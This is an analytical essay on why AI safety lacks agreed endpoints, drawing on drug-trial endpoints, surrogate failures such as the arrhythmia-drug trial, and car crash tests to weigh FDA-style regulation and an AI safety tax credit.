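# Why AI Safety Has No Agreed Endpoints, and What That Means for Regulation and Tax Incentives

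## What a safety endpoint is, and the claim that AI lacks one

Before a drug company starts a large clinical trial, it agrees with the regulator on what will count as success, such as fewer heart attacks within two years or longer survival. This outcome is called an endpoint. When the trial ends, the regulator uses the result to decide whether the company may sell the drug. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies also run safety tests, some elaborate, but no regulator treats a given score on any of them as proof that a general-purpose AI system is safe to sell.

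The contrast comes from *Racing to Safety* (2026), in which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, two law professors at the University of Alabama, propose a US tax credit for research on AI safety. They say AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe, because the companies keep the profits while everyone shares the worst risks. They model their proposal on the tax credit for rare-disease drugs, which covers 25% of research spending according to Orr's *Congress Must Fix the Inflation Reduction Act* (2023).

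The two professors concede a weakness in the analogy. According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed their earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, they accept that metrics for AI safety investment are still evolving, "unlike pharmaceutical outcomes with clear regulatory endpoints". Arbel (2026) makes the admission more bluntly in *Catalytic Regulation*, writing that "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI." The two professors still argue that governments should not wait, because waiting would favour capability (what a model can do) over safety (how far its use avoids causing harm). They want the tax authority to begin with broad kinds of spending that it can verify.

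### Five terms

The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) is a glossary by the joint Biomarker Working Group of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It gives the official American definition of an endpoint as a precisely defined variable that reflects an outcome of interest and that researchers analyse statistically to answer a particular question. An endpoint's definition must normally specify what researchers assess, when and with which instrument. "Better sleep" is too vague to be an endpoint, but a trial could use the change in average hours slept per night between week one and week twelve, as measured by a wrist monitor.

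Suppose a city wants to know whether free night buses make its roads safer. It could take as its *endpoint* the number of people that drunk drivers kill or injure over the next year. Such crashes are fairly rare, so a clear answer might take several years. The city might instead stop drivers at random on Saturday nights and record what share have been drinking. That share is a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measurement that replaces the outcome that matters because people have reason to think it predicts that outcome.

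A *threshold* is a level on some measure at which a rule requires action, such as the blood-alcohol limit of 0.08% in most American states. A *standard* is a published specification that lets different people do the same thing in the same way, such as the accuracy requirements for police breath-testing devices. A *regulatory framework* is the whole system that makes thresholds and standards binding and enforces them, including the statute, the police who test drivers and the courts that take away licences.

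A government can have some of these without the others. A legislature could limit how loudly drivers sing, publish a standard for the microphones that measure it, and enforce the limit strictly without saving anyone. The alcohol limit is worth enforcing because evidence links alcohol to crashes.

Drug regulators grade surrogate endpoints by the strength of the evidence behind them. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, gives tumour shrinkage as an example of a surrogate, and notes that FDA staff and manufacturers agree on endpoints between them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls a surrogate "validated" when a clear mechanism and strong clinical data show that changing it brings a specific benefit. A company can then win approval without proving the benefit directly. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but not enough data. It can support an accelerated approval,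 after which the FDA has required further trials to confirm the benefit. A "candidate" surrogate is still being evaluated. Most AI safety tests would be candidates at best under this grading.

### Three gaps inside one claim

An *established* endpoint has a definition, evidence that it tracks real harm or benefit, and an authority that accepts it and acts on the result. The claim that AI lacks one may therefore mean that the definition, the evidence or the authority is missing, and each gap needs a different remedy.

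One possibility is that nobody has agreed on the outcome. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Adam Gleave, who leads the safety research organisation FAR.AI, argued in March 2026 that the main obstacle to coordination is the lack of a shared, legible definition of a safe AI system, without which companies and governments cannot hold one another to account. "Safety" in AI also covers a wider range of harms than a migraine drug is judged on. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* page lists cyberattacks, misleading information and labour-market risks among the harms in that report.

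There is little agreement even where the harm is narrower. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, and found that 79% score models by the share of outcomes in one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the degrees they use. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that writes an insult once in a hundred tries can get the same score as one that explains how to make a poison just as often.

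A second possibility is that the outcome is clear but no test predicts it. Mental health chatbots are a good example because medicine already has outcomes for them, such as the standard depression rating scale listed in the FDA-NIH glossary. Yet *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review in which 50% of studies of older, rule-based chatbots tested clinical efficacy, compared with 16% of studies of chatbots built on language models. Much of the other evidence is about how users liked the conversation.

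Developers usually show that an automated judge's marks agree with human marks, or that a test ranks models as people would. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains why neither is enough to show that a test predicts an outcome. A company that changes its product and sees the test score rise needs to know whether a change in the score goes with a change in the outcome. To learn that, it needs a record of many past product changes, with the change in score and the change in outcome measured for each.

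This problem has long been familiar in medicine. A blood marker may correlate with survival across patients, while a drug that improves the marker does nothing for survival. Schultzberg proves that even when a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate within every experiment, the size of the surrogate's change may not help predict, across experiments, whether the outcome improves or worsens. This can happen, for instance, if the surrogate and the outcome are positively related in some experiments and negatively related in others. A surrogate can also fail that condition within each experiment and still predict the outcome perfectly across them.

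Schultzberg then tried the method on 183 experiments from the archive of the news site Upworthy. The score predicted the live result only weakly, although both measurements were precise, and the decision rule sent every change back for a live trial. The outcomes were commercial, so the work is not evidence about harm, but it shows that a safety regulator would need a long log of changes to models, with the test scores and the harms that followed. Developers hold much of this data. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* summarises that report as finding that developers often keep key information to themselves, and that tests before release do not always predict behaviour afterwards.

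The remaining possibility is that no authority accepts the test and acts on it. Drug regulators have a formal step called "qualification", in which the agency concludes that people can rely on a measuring tool for a stated purpose. Some AI products already go through a similar regulatory process. *Certified Safe* (2024) counts more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had approved by May 2024. A program that looks for tumours in scans has one job, so the agency can assess how well it performs that job. The claim that AI lacks endpoints is therefore too broad, but it holds for general-purpose models, especially frontier models, the most capable of these at a given time.

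An authority can also act without an endpoint. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, the White House used export controls that summer to restrict two of Anthropic's frontier models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic shut the models down, and Fable came back weeks later with new limits on what it would do. Cato complains that no public standard defined what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval in any form and has an interest in telling the story this way, but its complaint is specific, and a published criterion would have answered it.

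### Why the obstacle is empirical, and how far

An obstacle is empirical if a vote cannot remove it. Arbel asks what legislators should require if they had the will to regulate AI safety. Congress could require every frontier model to score 95 out of 100 on some benchmark and still not know whether anyone was safer. Arbel doubts such scores in particular because studies have found that safety scores are heavily correlated with capability. A company might therefore raise its safety score just by making its model more capable, and report this as progress on safety without having done any safety work.

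In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) contrast frontier AI with drugs, whose possible harms regulators mostly know. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and a large body of research lets regulators estimate the probability of liver damage and grade its severity. With frontier AI, nobody has a reliable list of the possible harms, let alone probabilities for them. The problem is worse because serious failures are so rare that neither an afternoon nor a year of testing reveals much, as Gleave pointed out at a July 2026 meeting described in FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

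Some of the disagreement is about values, which experiments cannot settle. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 is far more knowledgeable than GPT-2 but may still be judged less safe, since it can produce weapon designs that GPT-2 could not. A person who worries mostly about abusive language and a person who worries mostly about pathogens could accept all the same measurements and rank two models in opposite orders. Medicine has similar disputes, such as how much nausea a month of life is worth, but the regulator's choice of endpoint settles enough of them for measurement to start.

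The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) relays an argument from the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies produce evidence before they could sell them. If that is right, today's ignorance about AI is partly a result of weak regulation and is a poor reason for continuing it.

I would not take the argument to its extreme, and the history does not require it. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and experimental method, including some by cancer researchers outside the agency.

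 An order to produce evidence works best where somebody already has an idea of how to look for it.

### A model, a product and a piece of research

The claim also leaves open whether the endpoint would apply to a model or a product. A model is the trained system, while a product puts the model to some use, with its own filters, instructions and customers. Safety research may improve either one, or neither.

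Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue one side of this debate in *AI safety is not a model property*, where they compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, grants many of their points but holds that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or the setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) makes the same distinction in engineering terms. Traditional safety engineers assess a system "downstream", in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream", such as testing whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

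A simple calculation from Yu and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations in which such requests occur:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up about 0.05% of queries and hateful or toxic requests about 0.14%. Multiplying these shares by the fraction of requests the model didn't refuse gives exposures of roughly 11 and 69 per million queries, a sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates. Exposure would change if the same model were used in a homework app or an extremist forum, because the prevalence of these requests would be different. It also counts only bad answers, so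 it doesn't measure how many people are injured.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers try to provoke it, how they score its answers, which threat they have in mind and how they sample. An endpoint for a model would have to specify all four of these testing choices. Injuries or losses among the people a product affects could serve as an endpoint for the product, as long as somebody recorded them.

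Research needs a different measure again, because a study that rules out a promising technique may be valuable without making any product safer that year, and a company can make a product safer with an ordinary filter and no research. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* records Alan Chan, of the research group GovAI, saying that the field has almost no way to tell whether safety work is keeping pace with capabilities. The difference between research and product safety matters for the tax proposal because the concession in Narotzki's review compares metrics for safety *investment* with *outcomes* for drugs, which are different things. A clinical endpoint measures whether a drug works, not the value of a company's research. Even with a perfect safety test for models, the tax authority would still have to decide which research deserved the money.

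Anyone who proposes a measure of safety as the basis for a rule or a payment therefore has to answer three questions. The drink-driving limit is an example where these questions have good answers.

1. What outcome does it measure? For the alcohol limit, the outcome behind the measure is death and injury on the road.
2. How does anyone know that the test predicts that outcome? Researchers have compared the blood alcohol of drivers who crashed with that of drivers who did not.
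3. Who accepts the result, and with what consequence? Legislatures wrote the limit into law, courts accept an approved device's reading as evidence, and a driver over the limit can lose the licence.

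## Drug approval: how endpoints work and when they mislead

Lecanemab (brand name Leqembi) is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it twice in 2023, first based on a surrogate endpoint and then on a clinical one.

### One drug, from endpoint to decision

People with Alzheimer's care about how fast they lose their memory and independence. To measure that decline, Eisai, the Japanese company behind the drug, chose a scale called the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes. A trained rater interviews the patient and a carer about memory, orientation, judgement, community affairs, home life and personal care, then scores each area from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe), for a total of 0 to 18. Patients with early disease typically score between 0.5 and 6.

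According to Eisai's *Lecanemab PCNS Advisory Committee Briefing Document*, the FDA suggested this scale in 2013 draft guidance as a single measure of both thinking and daily function. The company and the agency discussed the design of the large trial in October 2018, and the first patient entered in March 2019. They kept negotiating the statistical analysis until September 2022, when Eisai finalized the plan before locking the data. The order matters because a company that picks its endpoint after seeing the results can pick whichever scale happened to improve.

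Eisai randomly assigned 898 people to lecanemab and 897 to a placebo for 18 months. The drug can cause brain swelling that shows up on scans, so a rater who saw the scans might guess who was taking it. Eisai therefore used raters who did not treat the patients and had no access to their scans or side-effect records.

Buracchio (2023) and her FDA colleagues, in *Introductory Comments*, told the agency's outside advisers that the average score worsened by 1.66 points on placebo and 1.21 on lecanemab, a difference of 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67). The FDA's preferred analysis, which excluded 68 patients at sites that had closed during the pandemic, gave a difference of 0.39. *US FDA adcom supports Leqembi for full approval* (Carey, 2023) reported that the advisers voted 6–0 that the trial had verified a clinical benefit. The FDA granted full approval the next month.

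The endpoint showed that the drug works, but not whether it works well enough. A gain of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale looks small. Eisai answers that patients on placebo lost only 1.66 points, so a drug that only slows the disease could not have produced a larger gain than that. Eisai also says that half a point in one area can be the difference between having slight difficulty and being unable to cope alone. Zeldes (2023), in *Testimony Before the FDA’s Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee*, opposed approval on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen, arguing that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. But both sides were at least arguing about the same trial and the same primary measure.

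### How the expected effect sets the number of patients

A trial's planners have to decide how many people to enrol before they know the result. For a comparison of two averages, a standard approximation is:

patients per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ expected difference)²

The spread is the standard deviation of patients' changes in score, a measure of how much those changes vary. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect to 5% if the drug has none. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real.

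The lecanemab results imply a spread of about 2.3 points. The confidence interval extends 0.22 either side of the estimate, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.112. With roughly 870 analysed patients in each group, patients' changes must vary by about 2.3 points to produce an error of that size. The formula then gives:

| Expected difference in score | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|
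| 0.90 points | about 100 |
| 0.45 points | about 410 |
| 0.225 points | about 1,640 |

Halving the expected effect quadruples the number of participants a trial needs. Sponsors usually enrol more people than the formula requires, because some drop out and because an 80% chance of success is low for such an expensive trial. A fifth of the lecanemab group in Eisai's trial had no final score, and the company added 200 patients when the pandemic made people miss doses.

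Nobody can yet do this calculation for the safety of a general-purpose AI model. It requires an agreed scale, some knowledge of how results vary on that scale, and a judgement about how large a difference is worth detecting.

### What it takes to validate a surrogate

Lecanemab had already reached the market through accelerated approval, which the FDA granted in January 2023. Its mid-stage trial of 856 patients had missed its main clinical endpoint, as Pink Sheet's *Leqembi Phase II Missed Clinical Endpoint* recounts, but the drug cleared amyloid, and the FDA judged that effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The large trial then provided evidence of a clinical benefit.

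The same surrogate, amyloid reduction, was a less clear guide to patient benefit for aducanumab, an earlier antibody. Dunn (2021), an FDA memorandum, described two trials with conflicting results on whether a high dose slowed decline. Amyloid fell even in the trial where patients did no better. The FDA still gave aducanumab accelerated approval based on the reduction in amyloid.

To validate a surrogate, statisticians need many randomised trials to see whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. One successful trial is not enough, nor is a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome among patients. Schultzberg's method similarly requires a long log of product changes.

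How well a surrogate endpoint predicts survival can differ between diseases. Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatments that delay progression have tended to lengthen life, so the measure predicts survival fairly well. The link is much weaker in advanced breast cancer, probably in part because many patients live a long time after their cancer progresses and receive several more treatments, which blur the effect of the first. Drug companies also use many surrogates in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer without strong evidence from pooled trials that these surrogates predict how patients fare.

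### The heart drugs that fixed the wrong thing

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involved extra heartbeats. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, which may then make it beat before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the reasoning of the time, which was that extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping, so a drug that suppressed them should prevent sudden death. Heart attack survivors with many extra beats did die suddenly more often.

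The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Its investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. They first tried up to three drugs on each person and checked the effect with a portable heart recorder. Of 2,309 recruits, 1,727 responded, and the investigators randomly assigned only these people to a drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the surrogate in everyone being compared.

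In the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), or nearly 50 extra deaths per thousand people treated. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs had visibly reduced, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

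*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier warning from a small trial of a related drug, lorcainide, in which 48 patients took the drug and 47 took a placebo. By the sixth week, only 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with recordings had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But nine people on lorcainide had died, against one on placebo. The investigators concluded that the drug was an effective treatment for arrhythmia, and noted that they had not designed the study to examine survival. The drug could have looked effective partly because patients who died were missing from the recordings.

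Such a failure can be generalized too far. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that cardiologists applied the result to related drugs and to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not covered. Evidence for or against a surrogate applies only to a limited range of cases. For an AI test, that range would depend on the type of model and the people using it.

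### Safety is an open list

Regulators seldom judge a drug's safety by a single endpoint chosen in advance. They record whatever goes wrong, compare the trial groups and decide whether the benefit justifies the harm.

In the lecanemab trial, 89% of patients on the drug and 82% on placebo had at least one adverse event. The table includes a few lines from the lists that Eisai and Buracchio's colleagues gave the advisers.

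| Event | Lecanemab | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the infusion | 26% | 7% |
| Brain swelling or fluid on a scan | 13% | 2% |
| Small bleeds in the brain | 14% | 8% |
| Brain haemorrhage over 1 cm | 6 people | none |
| Death | 6 people | 7 people |

Regulators have no formula for deciding from this table whether to approve the drug. Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, and the FDA's reviewers thought that warnings and extra brain scans could reduce the danger. The hardest case was people with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE ε4. A third of those on lecanemab had brain swelling, and they were the only subgroup in which the main endpoint did not favour the drug. The reviewers pointed out that this group was small and that its other measures did favour lecanemab. They discussed benefit and risk and left the question to judgement.

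Monitoring continues after approval because a trial of this size can miss rare harms. The FDA ordered a study that follows patients in a registry and records swelling, bleeding and seizures, including among those at highest risk. The agency also receives reports of problems from doctors, insurers and manufacturers, and searches electronic health records for patterns. The AI Now Institute cautions that the agency's powers are weaker at this stage than before a drug goes on sale, when the company has the most reason to cooperate.

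Eyal-Cohen and Arbel concede that drugs have clear endpoints. This is generally true for efficacy, but drug safety looks more like AI safety, since in both fields the possible harms cannot all be listed in advance and some appear only after release. Drug regulators, however, have a comparison group, a count of how many people took the drug, doctors who notice when a patient falls ill, and a measured benefit to weigh against the harms. Developers of general-purpose AI seldom have any of these in a form a regulator could use.

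### Whether the measures or the powers came first

*Certified Safe* recounts how the FDA acquired its powers before scientists had fully settled how to measure drugs. This history suggests that an agency can act before endpoints exist.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of a drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. An American Medical Association laboratory identified the poison after doctors began reporting deaths. So a usable toxicity test existed, but no law required the company to run one.

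In 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had only 60 days to object and could not demand proof that the drug worked. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress gave the agency 180 days and the power to require trials showing that a drug worked.

Crude safety tests existed before the agency could require them, but Congress imposed a general duty to show efficacy before many of the particular endpoints existed, including the dementia scale used in the lecanemab trial. The AI Now Institute describes the agency's history as full of disputes about how to measure a drug's effects and what to count as evidence.

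Thalidomide is the strongest example in favor of acting early. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it before anyone had established that it caused birth defects. The law required the company to show that the drug was safe, so she did not need an endpoint for birth defects. A regulator that can refuse approval for lack of evidence can prevent harms that nobody has yet thought of.

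But Kelsey was reviewing one compound for stated uses, and researchers already knew how to study poisons. An AI regulator would have the same power to refuse approval but would know far less about what evidence should change its decision.

### An FDA for AI

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, called for AI companies to convince a regulator before they release a product, as drug companies must. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* quotes him as saying that a drug company has to do "about a billion dollars worth of work" first, and that this is the least we should have for AI. He later gave a standard of proof in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, asking for very good statistical evidence that a model "does more good than harm". He compared releasing models and suing afterwards to the way the world treated thalidomide.

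Hinton's standard is the one the FDA applied to lecanemab, and it requires measuring both benefit and harm. AI policy has concentrated on harm. The AI Now Institute argues that regulators should judge efficacy and safety together, because nobody can say whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefit. It also notes that the makers of general-purpose systems rarely make specific claims that anyone could test. There is no obvious trial to run on a model sold for almost any purpose, because its maker has made no claim as specific as Eisai's that lecanemab slows decline in early Alzheimer's disease.

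Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a licence that depends on experiments. It suits products that a regulator can define, test on large samples and check for well-understood risks. They think frontier AI fits badly because the regulated product is hard to define, several companies may contribute to it, and harm from one system can spread to others. They expect that better testing and experience with lighter rules could make approval more workable.

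The most detailed plan comes from Cole Salvador, who wrote *Certified Safe* as a Harvard undergraduate. He borrows mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, and it works like this:

1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation applies for permission. It describes its security measures and forecasts what the model will be able to do at various stages of training.
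2. During training, the regulator compares those forecasts with the model's measured abilities. A model that learns faster than its makers predicted is a reason to change course.
3. The regulator meanwhile writes a list of requirements, called a certification basis, and the developer plans an experiment for each one.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them. If the model passes, the regulator sets out where and how the company may deploy it.
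5. Monitoring continues, and the regulator can order a recall.

The endpoints would go in the third step. For aircraft, there are thousands of specific conditions. One requires that a flight attendant have an emergency way into the cockpit in case the pilots collapse. Engineers can write that requirement because they know that pilots sometimes collapse and know what would help.

Salvador admits that the AI list may be the hardest part of his plan. Some harms will be unforeseen. Regulators may also assume that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible one, a mistake that Carpenter and Ezell also warn about. And a model might meet each requirement separately but still fail when several small problems combine. Two of his three urgent recommendations are to improve testing methods and to start writing the list. The plan therefore gives the regulator a procedure but leaves others to work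 out the endpoints.

Staffing is also a problem. The FAA's certification service employs over 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, while only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government. Salvador replies that a regulator would see every applicant's confidential results and so gradually learn things no single company knows.

#### Models with no single use

Critics of an FDA for AI often point out that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The AI Now Institute, which is sympathetic to the FDA's approach, agrees that this makes a base model hard to evaluate. It would scrutinize particular applications most closely, because each has a specific task that can be tested, and would require the base model's developer to document how it built the model and what data it used.

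Requiring approval for particular applications of a model would work well for a program that screens job applicants. It would do less to stop someone from using a model to attack a power grid, since the attacker would not apply for approval. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that the regulators of particular applications would have enough access to the underlying model to judge its safety.

Salvador would license a model for particular settings. This resembles the FDA's approval of lecanemab, which covers patients in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease because the trials enrolled only those patients. A company might get permission to use a model internally, or to offer it through a monitored service, but not to publish it for anyone to download. This helps by limiting who can use the model and how, but a monitored service may still have millions of users, each with their own purposes, and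 a regulator still has to decide which of those purposes to test.

#### Models that change within months

The other common objection is that trials take too long. More than four years passed between the first patient in Eisai's large trial of lecanemab and full approval. The drug stayed the same during the trial, but AI developers replace or update their models within months, so a verdict that took four years would describe a product that nobody used any more.

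Salvador proposes starting early, so that the experiments are ready when the model is, and monitoring the model after release. He cites the FAA, which grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024, long after certifying it. The AI Now Institute also wants active monitoring, because an AI system, unlike a pill, can change after release. These measures don't make a slow harm appear sooner. If a chatbot gradually worsens its users' depression over a year, the regulator needs either a year of data or a surrogate endpoint that predicts the harm.

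Accelerated approval may therefore be a better model for AI than the full process Hinton describes. The FDA let Eisai sell lecanemab based on a plausible surrogate, before the agency had reviewed the large trial that measured what patients cared about. It warned that continued approval might depend on that trial confirming a benefit. An AI regulator could likewise accept a promising test for a limited release, on condition that the developer records what happens to the people affected and loses permission if the harms are too great. The regulator would have to enforce those conditions. The heart-drug trial shows the danger of treating an improvement in a surrogate as proof that a product is safe.

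## Car safety: why a crash test predicts crashes it did not stage

Unlike a drug trial, which enrols hundreds of people who resemble the drug's future patients, a crash test wrecks one car, at one speed, against a type of barrier that few drivers will ever hit. Regulators and car buyers still treat the result as evidence about collisions with trees, vans and lamp posts. They can do so because engineers know a lot about how collisions injure people, and because researchers have checked test results against road deaths.

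### One car, one wall, two dummies

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA, regulates car safety in the United States. For its consumer ratings it crashes new cars head-on into a flat, rigid barrier at 35 mph (56 km/h). In one such test the car's front end crumpled by 44 centimetres, and sensors in the two front-seat dummies recorded these loads:

| Measurement | Driver: limit | Driver: result | Passenger: limit | Passenger: result |
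|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head injury criterion | 700 | 460 | 700 | 369 |
| Chest compression (mm) | 63 | 22 | 52 | 15 |
| Neck tension (newtons) | 4,170 | 1,212 | 2,620 | 467 |
| Thigh force, worse leg (newtons) | 10,008 | 1,881 | 6,805 | 3,228 |

Most of the passenger's limits are lower because that dummy represents a small woman, while the driver's represents an average man.

All of these readings are surrogates. The federal rule on frontal crashes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2008), aims to reduce deaths and injuries, but its requirements are limits on the forces and accelerations measured on dummies.

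The head injury criterion (HIC) combines how hard the head decelerates with how long the deceleration lasts:

HIC = duration × (average acceleration)^2.5

Duration is in seconds and acceleration in multiples of gravity (g). A computer tries every stretch of the recording up to 15 milliseconds long and keeps the highest score. A head that slowed at a steady 62 g for 15 milliseconds would score about 460, like the driver's in this test, and one that slowed at 74 g for the same time would reach the limit of 700. Doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by nearly six, while doubling the duration doubles it.

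Mueller, in a conference paper on head injuries, traces the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) to experiments on cadavers, in which researchers recorded the accelerations at which skulls began to fracture and took a fracture as a sign of brain injury. Later researchers used such data to plot the probability of a fracture at each level of HIC. To enlarge the sample, *Head Injury Risk Assessment for Forehead Impacts* (1996) also counted lighter blows that had left some skulls intact before a heavier one broke them.

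The limits are inexact. Chan, Lu and colleagues proposed a related measure in *Development of a Generalized Linear Skull Fracture Criterion* and estimated that the risk of fracture stays at or below 15% up to 124 g, with a 95% confidence band from 96 to 144 g. A limit of this kind reflects the risk a regulator will tolerate, and the data leave some doubt about which acceleration produces that risk.

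Researchers can check whether good crash-test results mean fewer deaths, because police record fatal crashes and the vehicles in them. Since 1995, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has run its own frontal test, in which 40% of the car's front end hits a deformable barrier at 40 mph. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) cites a finding that drivers of cars with a good rating had 74% lower odds of dying in a head-on collision than drivers of cars with a poor one. A later IIHS summary puts the reduction at 46% when the other vehicle is similar.

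The ratings are a rough guide. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found a clear trend toward lower driver death rates in better-rated cars, but cars with the two middle ratings did not always fall between those rated good and poor. The ratings are also comparable only between cars of similar size. As IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* explains, when a car hits a fixed barrier, the only weight involved is its own. So a small car with a good rating may protect its driver less well than a large car with a mediocre one.

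### The toy that listens for "help"

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that AI cannot have anything like a crash test. The group, computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reason roughly as follows:

1. A test can show that a product is safe only if a causal theory links the cases somebody tested to the cases nobody tested.
2. Cars and drugs have such theories. Newton's second law (force = mass × acceleration) implies that a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h will withstand slower ones. Pharmacology implies that a dose scaled to body weight will act similarly in future patients of similar weight.
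3. Deep learning, the method behind chatbots, has no such theory. Training adjusts billions of numbers to exploit any useful pattern in the data, and nobody can say which patterns the finished model relies on.
4. So no benchmark, however large, can certify that a deep-learning model is safe.

One example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. The regulator tests it with six requests. The three dangerous ones ask for help building a bomb, help with a play about building one, and help with a recipe for "explosive bomb cakes". The safe ones concern a tent, a school play and a chocolate cake. The toy responds correctly to all six. But the word "help" appears in every dangerous request and in none of the safe ones, so a toy that only checked for that word would also pass. It would then answer a child who said "provide instructions for building a bomb".

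Real models have taken such shortcuts. Stanovsky and colleagues mention models that tended to answer yes to any question containing "Do you see a", and others that labelled every sports photograph as tennis. They conclude that a human should oversee any use where regulators consider a malfunction too dangerous, whatever the model's scores. They also conclude that other uses should carry warning labels like those on cigarettes.

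### Cars that passed the wrong tests

Passing a fast crash test is weaker evidence of safety in slow crashes than Newton's law alone would imply. The force on the car falls with speed, but the person inside also meets an air bag, and a bag that inflates hard enough to stop an average man can injure someone smaller who sits closer to it. Mechanics can explain these injuries, but someone first had to ask what happens to a small woman in a slow crash. In 2000 NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* required carmakers to design air bags that would cause fewer serious injuries, particularly to small women and young children. NHTSA added dummies of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old, along with barrier crashes at 20 to 25 mph for adults without seat belts.

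A bigger gap appeared in August 2012, when IIHS introduced its small-overlap test. In this test, only the outer quarter of the car's front end, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph, as when a car clips a tree or a pole. The impact mostly misses the structures designed to crumple. Claims Journal (2012) listed the first results, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars already on sale. Two earned a good rating, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The poor-rated cars included the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4.

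Research cited by Cicchino found that, among cars with good ratings in the older IIHS test, small-overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats. Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL Volvo S60 draw top ratings in new IIHS frontal crash* quotes Adrian Lund, then the president of IIHS, as saying that most carmakers designed their vehicles "to ace" the existing frontal tests and had not addressed this problem.

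Much like the toy's designers, carmakers had met the test but missed a danger close to it. Their advantage was that engineers could see why the cars had failed, for example because the crash forced a wheel back into the footwell, and could suggest wider front structures as a remedy. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good in the new test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* puts the reduction for cars rated marginal at 5%, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

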